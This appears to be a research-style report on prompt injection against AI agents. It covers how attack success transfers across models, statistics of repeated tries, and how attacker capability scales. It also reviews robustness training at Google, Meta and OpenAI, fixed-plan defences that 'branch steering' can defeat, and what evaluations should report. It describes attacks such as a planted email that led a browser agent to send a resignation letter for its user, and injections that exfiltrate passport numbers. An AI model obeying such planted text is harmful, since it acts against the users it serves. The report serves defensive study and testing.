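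Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while the attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. This may be true, but the same pattern would appear if there were only one kind of weakness and some attacks were simply stronger than others. Suppose that the chance of success depends only on the strength of the attack and the resistance of the model:

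logit P(attack i works on model j) = strength(i) − resistance(j)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Any attack that broke Opus 4.5 must then have been strong, so it should work on most other models. An attack that broke Qwen3 VL could be weak, because participants had little reason to improve something that already worked. This would produce the pattern in the table without any difference in kind.

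The attacks on Opus 4.5 may also look more transferable than they are. Only 44 of the rerun attacks originally targeted it, and participants in the main competition broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Those 13 scenarios may be easy to attack on any model. The attacks on Qwen probably cover many scenarios in which nobody broke Opus.

Someone with the full data could test whether models have different kinds of weakness by fitting the equation above with an extra term for each scenario. If the equation then predicted the results well, there would be no need to suppose different kinds. A group of attacks that beat a robust model but failed against a weak one in the same scenario would be evidence for different kinds. There are hints of this in the competition, where some of the strategies that worked best on open models were not among the best on Claude or GPT models.

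Either way, an attack that works on the most robust agent is likely to threaten most of the others.

### Two hundred tries

Attackers who can retry are more likely to succeed than the success rate per attempt suggests, but in Anthropic's computer-use test, retrying helped less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of working. Against Opus 4.7 with thinking on, 0.46% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0046)²⁰⁰, or about 60%, and the attacker would be expected to succeed in 8 or 9 of the 14 scenarios. It succeeded in only one. Against Opus 4.8, the rate was 7.14%, which would make success in every scenario nearly certain under the same assumption, but the attacker succeeded in only seven.

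The table compares these predictions with the results, all with thinking on and no safeguards. The last column gives the success rate within the scenarios that the attacker broke.

| Model and test | Scenarios broken, if tries were alike and independent | Scenarios actually broken | Success rate in those scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, computer use | 8.5 of 14 | 1 | 6.5% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use | 8.1 of 14 | 3 | 2.0% |
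| Opus 4.8, computer use | 14.0 of 14 | 7 | 14% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 39.6 of 40 | 24 | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 40.0 of 40 | 23 | 12% |

All 13 successful attempts against Opus 4.7 in computer use came from a single scenario, which would almost never happen by chance if the scenarios were equally hard. A user whose task resembled that scenario would face a risk of 6.5% per attempt, while the attacker never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, so the average of 0.46% doesn't describe the risk in any single scenario. Mythos Preview has almost the same average, but its successful attacks are spread over three scenarios, with a lower success rate in each.

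Successful text-based attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra in *Climbing the Hill* were also clustered. If the tries were independent, the first-try success rate would give about a 67% chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, but the measured figure was 29.9%.

The clusters could come from agents having blind spots in particular situations, or from an adaptive attacker reusing a wording that works. If the attacker reuses one for the rest of its 200 tries, 13 successes might be one lucky discovery and 12 repeats. In the Arena, successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely. Gray Swan could test which explanation fits Opus 4.7 by restarting Shade from scratch several times. If the same scenario broke every time, the agent would have a weakness there, but if a different one broke each time, the clusters would have more to do with luck.

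The other 13 scenarios aren't necessarily safe. *SIR* found that MUZZLE succeeded mostly on the tasks that were easiest for it, while the stronger attacker broke many more, so one attacker may break a scenario that another never does. The sample is also very small. If the 14 scenarios were a random sample of situations an agent might meet, one broken scenario would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with Shade being able to break anywhere from 0.2% to 34% of such situations.

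Counting broken scenarios has its own drawback, because a scenario with one lucky success counts as much as a scenario with 200. The share of computer-use scenarios broken for Opus 4.8 was higher with safeguards (57.1%) than without them (50%), because a single attempt succeeded in a scenario where none had before, even though the share of successful attempts fell. Developers could avoid both problems by publishing the success rate for each scenario.

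The number of tries a real attacker gets depends on the attack. Anthropic points out that outsiders usually don't know exactly how someone has set up an agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The shuttle company has an easier time because it can put up one note and wait for hundreds of booking agents to visit the page. But each visit is another try of the same text, so the company learns little from the failures unless it checks which agents bought a shuttle ride.

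### Do more capable models write better injections?

An attack's success may depend as much on the attacker's capability as on the agent's. The largest controlled study is of jailbreaks, not injections. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, succeeded more often (rank correlation above 0.84). Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

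*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that stronger attacker models wrote more effective injections, unless their safety training made them refuse. This agrees with the jailbreak results on the attacker's side. Injections might still differ from jailbreaks in other ways, because the attacker has to disguise an instruction in a web page or email instead of talking the model into answering a forbidden question.

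Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how the attacker's strength affects results on current models. Their attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, it tries to make a text-based agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that logs a health measurement while the user is booking a tutoring session. The targets included four versions of Gemini and open models such as Kimi K3. All of them, including some that had looked robust on public benchmarks, became markedly easier to break when the attacker was more capable.

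Kurakin and colleagues made most of these goals harmless so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous. But an agent that logs a pointless measurement might still refuse to send someone a password, so the results are better evidence about harmless unwanted actions than about credential theft.

Training a model specifically to attack can matter more than its general capability. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find injections by having it compete against defending models that were learning at the same time. The paper compares it with human red-teamers and GPT-5.5 on scenarios from the Arena. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either, with 84% against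 13% for the humans, according to The Decoder. OpenAI ran the comparison itself. GPT-Red could also query its target repeatedly, so the gap reflects repeated attempts as well as skill.

In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. If automated attackers have since become better than human ones, a competition among humans is no longer the most demanding test of an agent.

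### If attackers and agents improve together

Panfilov and colleagues model attack success as a function of the gap between attacker and target. For a given target,

logit(success rate) = a + b × (attacker capability − target capability)

where a and b come from the data, and each capability is the logit of a benchmark score. The next table applies this to injections with invented numbers. It assumes that a = −1 and b = 1.5 for every agent, and that each generation of models gains one unit of capability.

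| Agent | Success rate of the original attacker | Success rate of an attacker from the same generation |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 27% | 27% |
| Second generation | 8% | 27% |
| Third generation | 2% | 27% |

A developer that kept testing against the original attacker would report steady improvement, but users facing up-to-date attackers would be no safer than before. An agent that nobody updated would become steadily more vulnerable. Second-generation attacks would succeed against the first-generation agent 62% of the time, and third-generation attacks would succeed 88% of the time.

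Agents could fare worse than the equation predicts, because it assumes that resistance grows automatically with capability. For injections, that link appears weak at best. Attackers' skill does seem to grow with general capability, and OpenAI expects its automated attackers to improve as their underlying models do. If developers did nothing more to improve robustness, attack success would then tend to rise over time.

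Developers can attack a model privately for months before release, with more information about its behaviour than outsiders get, and train it on whatever they find. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, using GPT-Red as the attacker, and The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can learn to resist only the particular attacker it was trained against. The attackers in *Climbing the Hill*, which were unrelated to GPT-Red, succeeded much more often against the smaller Luna and Terra variants, though OpenAI may have trained those differently from Sol, and the tests were different.

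To find out whether attackers or agents are improving faster, a tester would have to keep each generation of attackers and run all of them against each generation of agents. Testing successive agents against the same attacker would show how much agents had improved, and testing successive attackers against the same agent would show how much attackers had improved. The success rate of each year's attackers against that year's agents would show whether users were any safer. Outsiders can't currently run all these tests because most groups keep their best attackers private for fear of misuse.

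## What the evidence implies for training future agents

Users want agents that find the right page, read it correctly and finish the job, so developers can't keep agents clumsy for the sake of security. Training should instead reduce adoption. Several developers have published accounts of how they do this, though most measured results come from agents that read text.

### How robustness training works

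A developer who wants the booking agent to stop buying shuttles can collect ordinary booking tasks, plant instructions on the pages and run the agent on them. Whenever the agent adds a shuttle, the developer has found an attack to train on. The developer then adjusts the model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a good response to the same page, such as continuing to book the room. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task many times, the developer's software scores each run, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then looks for attacks that still work on the updated agent and repeats the process.

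An agent scored only on resisting injections could get full marks by doing nothing. Wallace and colleagues therefore rewarded models for resisting GPT-Red's attacks while also completing the original task. Anthropic says it plants injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent.

### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections in the text that software tools return. The team first wrote varied conversations containing private information, such as a passport number. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that made the model send this information to the attacker.

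To get example responses for training, the researchers ran the model on the same conversations with an added warning not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Another model, given only the user's request and the response, filtered out responses that didn't fit the request. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini on the remaining responses and added reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example responses.

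The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when optimised separately against each model. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

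The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. However, much of the improvement was against Beam Search, which builds strings of words and symbols that needn't make sense. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary sentences, as an attacker would on a web page, and their average success rate fell only from 91% to 62%. Training also didn't consistently increase the number of queries needed to find an attack. The best TAP attacks took 2,160 queries to develop against Gemini 2.5 in each setting, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

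Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains why training helped less against attacks in ordinary language. If so, greater capability made the model more susceptible to these attacks, while training made it less so. They report no results for a Gemini 2.5 without the robustness training, so we can't tell how strong either effect was.

They also ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one, so testing with only these attacks would have made the improvement look much bigger than it did with fresh attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That is some evidence that the training didn't seriously damage the model's ordinary usefulness, but it doesn't show whether an agent still follows the legitimate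 instructions on a booking page.

### Training on adoption alone

The method in *Meta-SecAlign* isolates adoption more cleanly. In one example, the user asks for a recipe and supplies the word "omelette" as data. The researchers add an unrelated question about the origins of yoga to the data. Before training, they have the model answer the recipe request without the injection, which gives the preferred response, and answer the yoga question by itself, which gives the rejected response. Training then minimises

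loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the yoga answer to the recipe. The model has no page to find and no attack to carry out, so each example teaches it only whether to obey an instruction that it has certainly received.

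Training a model to ignore injections can teach it the wrong rule. When the researchers always put the injection at the end of the data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. Sometimes the last instruction was the user's request, and the model returned nothing. It solved 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84.5% when about half of the training injections came at the beginning. A computer-use agent could learn a similar shortcut. If every injection in its training appeared in a pop-up, it might learn to ignore pop-ups, including the cookie notices it has to close.

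The next table shows results for two Qwen models before and after this training. SEP and TaskTracker test whether a model answers a question planted in its data, while the AgentDojo attacks require it to use tools.

| Test | Qwen3 4B, before | Qwen3 4B, after | Qwen3.6 27B, before | Qwen3.6 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, attacks succeeded | 97.3% | 5.8% | 98.9% | 6.4% |
| TaskTracker, attacks succeeded | 13.9% | 0.2% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
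| AgentDojo, attacks succeeded | 3.4% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 43.3% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

Training sharply reduced every attack success rate and lowered each model's score on ordinary tasks by only one or two points. However, the attacks were fixed and simple, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

### Why each new model needs retraining

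The untrained Qwen models also show that a model can appear robust to injections because it lacks the skill to carry them out. On SEP, where an attack needs only to get a certain word into the answer, at least one of six versions of the attack succeeded almost every time against both models. On AgentDojo, the larger model carried out nearly eight times as many attacks as the smaller one. A developer who tested the smaller model only on AgentDojo might have concluded that it hardly needed robustness training, and then released a far more vulnerable successor.

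Lack of skill is probably only part of the explanation. Answering a planted question in TaskTracker takes little skill, yet the larger model did so more than twice as often, so it may also have a stronger tendency to follow instructions. The two models come from different generations of Qwen, which could account for some of the difference.

In other model families, too, more capable models aren't necessarily more robust. In *Meta-SecAlign*, the most capable of three Llama models without the paper's defensive training was the most vulnerable on every benchmark compared. Shi and colleagues have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and have seen no improvement in robustness to match the large gains in capability. Versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

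Developers should therefore repeat the training and testing for each new model, even if the previous one looked safe. They should probably regenerate the training examples too. When *Meta-SecAlign* replaced the Llama model's own responses with ones written by GPT-5, SEP attacks on the trained model succeeded 36.2% of the time instead of 4.0%, and the model completed fewer ordinary tasks. Responses from a model's own predecessor might work better than those from another company's model, but developers should not assume so.

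Retraining matters most for long and complicated attacks, where better skills can still raise the success rate.

### What a weak agent's failures can teach

A weak agent is also a poor source of training examples. The table applies the first section's invented probabilities for the weak and strong agents to 1,000 attacks.

| What happened (invented figures) | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
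| Never reached the injection | 400 | 50 |
| Reached it but didn't read it | 180 | 19 |
| Read it and rejected it | 84 | 559 |
| Adopted it but botched the attack | 235 | 37 |
| Completed the attack | 101 | 335 |

If the developer rewarded every run in which the attack failed, the weak agent would earn 899 rewards, but it rejected the injection in only 84 of those runs, or 9%. Most of its rewards would be for getting lost, missing the text or making mistakes. For the strong agent, 84% of the rewards would be for rejecting the injection.

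Requiring the agent to also finish the user's task removes some of the undeserved rewards, because an agent that is too confused to book the room no longer earns one. But an agent that books the room without noticing the shuttle note still gets the full reward, and learns nothing about what to do when it notices such a note.

Attacks that an agent obeys but fails to complete are more useful for training, though developers may discard them. In the Gemini tests, the model often obeyed an injection by emailing the attacker but wrote "PLACEHOLDER" where private information, such as a passport number, should have been. Shi and colleagues weren't sure whether such attacks were worth developing further, and they built their fine-tuning examples only from attacks that fully succeeded. The failed emails would have been good examples for teaching a model not to obey injections, because the model had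 already obeyed the attacker and its successor might include the real information.

A developer could avoid these problems by starting training runs at a screen that shows the injection in text large enough for the agent to read, and by penalising the agent when it starts to pursue the attacker's goal. The penalty shouldn't apply when an agent opens the shuttle page only to check whether a shuttle is compulsory, because an agent that learned never to check would be less useful.

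The web tests in *Meta-SecAlign* show that counting the attacks that divert an agent can reveal an effect of training that counting only completed attacks could miss. *Meta-SecAlign* ran the 84 attacks in *WASP* on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, using text versions of the pages. Training reduced the number of attacks that diverted the agent from 17 to 1, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Completed attacks fell from 2 to 0, a change that could easily be due to chance. Ordinary task completion fell from 62.2% to 59.5%, a difference of one task out of 37.

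### From text to screens

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training for an agent that works much more like a computer-use agent. The agent in the Atlas web browser views pages and acts through clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack this agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the Atlas agent would produce. The attacker uses this feedback to revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist.

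In one attack found this way, a planted email contained instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker can steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. A weak agent would never finish such attacks, so a developer can find this kind of weakness only by attacking the agent it is about to release.

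OpenAI showed the updated agent flagging the resignation email to the user. But a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. One fixed failure is very weak evidence that the agent became more robust in general.

Training on text may not be enough for agents that work from screenshots. *Meta-SecAlign* assumes that the software marks which parts of the model's input are untrusted. Marking a whole screenshot as untrusted wouldn't be enough, because the agent needs some of the instructions in it. The paper also notes that an adaptive attack using images has since succeeded against its trained Qwen3.6 27B. Adaptive text attacks also beat models trained this way, so the use of images may not explain that attack's success.

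The largest training effort that a developer has described has also focused less on screens. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on tasks that combine text with images and on multi-turn attacks, and that they plan to add more of both. An agent booking a hotel from screenshots has to interpret text and images together and faces attacks that can develop over several turns.

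### Will training keep lowering success rates?

OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind, and it expects each generation of models to help make the next one safer. Wallace and colleagues found that robustness improves when they jointly increase how long the attacker searches, how long the attacker and defenders train against each other, and how many environments they train in. Developers also have an advantage over outside attackers because they can read their agent's private reasoning and see why an attack failed.

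Some evidence supports this optimism. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red, failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injections (The Hacker News, 2026). But on Gray Swan's benchmark of human-written attacks, the two models were almost equally vulnerable. The two tests differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that even a very large training effort can improve robustness to one kind of attack while barely changing it for another.

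Sceptics expect this to continue, since developers can train only on attacks somebody has thought of. Shi and colleagues used the same attack methods in training and testing, and they say nobody can quantify how much protection the training gives against other methods. In *Meta-SecAlign*, an attacker with access to the model's weights still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the trained 70-billion-parameter model, down from 98.1%. Attackers don't have that access to Claude or GPT models, so the figure is probably too pessimistic for those models.

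The public competition also supports the sceptics. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. This may overstate how many different attacks exist, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates and a participant could reuse a successful template with small changes.

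Both sides accept that some attacks will get through. OpenAI expects prompt injection to persist, much as online scams do. They disagree about whether a low success rate is good enough, which depends on how many injections agents encounter and how much damage each successful one does. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeted against Claude Fable 5.1. At that rate, a million encounters with attacks of the same quality would produce about 700 successes. That might be tolerable if each one cost someone a small sum, such as a shuttle fare, but not if each one emptied a bank account.

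### Planning before looking at the screen

People who find that risk too high would prefer a design in which the agent can't take instructions from planted text at all. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by splitting the agent into two models. The first, a planner, sees the user's request but never the screen. It writes a complete program for the task before the agent acts, including what to do if things go wrong. Ordinary software then runs the program, and a vision model looks at the screenshots to answer the program's queries.

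For the hotel booking, the program might check whether a cookie notice is visible and, if so, click its button. It would then check that the results page has loaded, search again if it hasn't, and click the cheapest room with free cancellation. The vision model reads the shuttle note, but it can only return things like coordinates or a description of the page. The program has no step that buys a shuttle, so the note can't cause the agent to buy one.

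The same idea had already worked for agents that call software tools, where plans are short. Screens are much less predictable. The plans for computer tasks averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and had about 40 branches instead of 4. Roughly half of each plan covered situations that never arose.

An attacker can still deceive the vision model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie notice inside an advert. When the program queried the vision model for the cookie notice's location, the model returned the location of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker steers the agent into a branch that its plan already contains. Checking the page's code caught the trick in simple adverts but not in more elaborate ones. A second model, used as a check, could not reliably catch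 fake notices without also rejecting legitimate content.

### The price of a fixed plan

The main objection to this design is that it restricts what agents can do. A user may ask an agent to follow an installation guide it finds online, as in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The planner can't write out the steps in advance because they are in the guide, which it isn't allowed to see. Foerster and colleagues agree that such tasks are the design's main limitation.

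It also fails more often on tasks that it does allow. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 ordinary computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. They report that it keeps up to 57% of the original performance, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the figure is 28.4%. The difference matters for tasks like booking a hotel, where five attempts could produce several bookings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence because Claude would probably fail some of the 109 tasks if it tried them again.

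The loss was small for UI-TARS, a much weaker agent, probably because a stronger model was now doing the planning. UI-TARS completed 60 of 339 tasks without the defence and 51 in one attempt with it. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many with the second model's checks.

Foerster and colleagues reply that better planners should reduce these losses. They compared nine planners on 17 tasks. The best, GPT-5, completed 12, while weaker planners left out the branches needed to recover from unexpected events. If they are right, a stronger planner in this design makes the agent more useful without making it more likely to obey planted text, because the planner never sees that text. Users could also inspect the plan before it runs.

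Developers can combine training with restrictions. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5. Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut this to 6.2%. The warning alone had held attacks on the older Gemini 2.0 to a 10.8% success rate, so most of the protection came from the warning. But like a fixed plan, the warning protects users partly by blocking things they may want, such as sharing an address with a hotel.

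Fixed plans would suit predictable, high-stakes tasks, such as paying a known supplier, and trained agents with limited access would suit open-ended ones. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow instructions and check any action it asks them to confirm. Training is still useful with a fixed plan, because the vision model has to recognise a fake cookie notice.

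### What evaluations should report

Developers can't determine what to train from a single attack success rate, because the rate can be low for reasons that won't apply to the next model. They could instead publish a count for each stage of the attack.

| Stage | What to count | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Runs in which the injection appeared on the screen | Search the saved screenshots for the planted text |
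| Reading | Runs in which the agent could make out the words | Have a copy of the agent transcribe the same screen |
| Adopting | Runs in which the agent began to pursue the attacker's goal | Use model judges and check a sample by hand |
| Completing | Runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved | Check the final state with a script |

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) already divides the later part of an attack in a similar way. It records whether the agent went to the attacker's page, whether it interacted with that page, and whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a fake sign-in form. All three measures come from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, so no AI judge has to interpret the run. They don't show whether an agent that stayed away had read the injection, and they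 can't separate the stages when a single click downloads a malicious file.

Each report should also include the rate at which the agent follows harmless on-screen instructions that it needs for the user's task. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 lack this figure. Testing should include both new attacks developed against the new model and the old attacks, which show whether earlier weaknesses have returned.

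Developers should repeat the tests when they change the software around a model, such as its screenshot resolution or step limit, even if the model stays the same.
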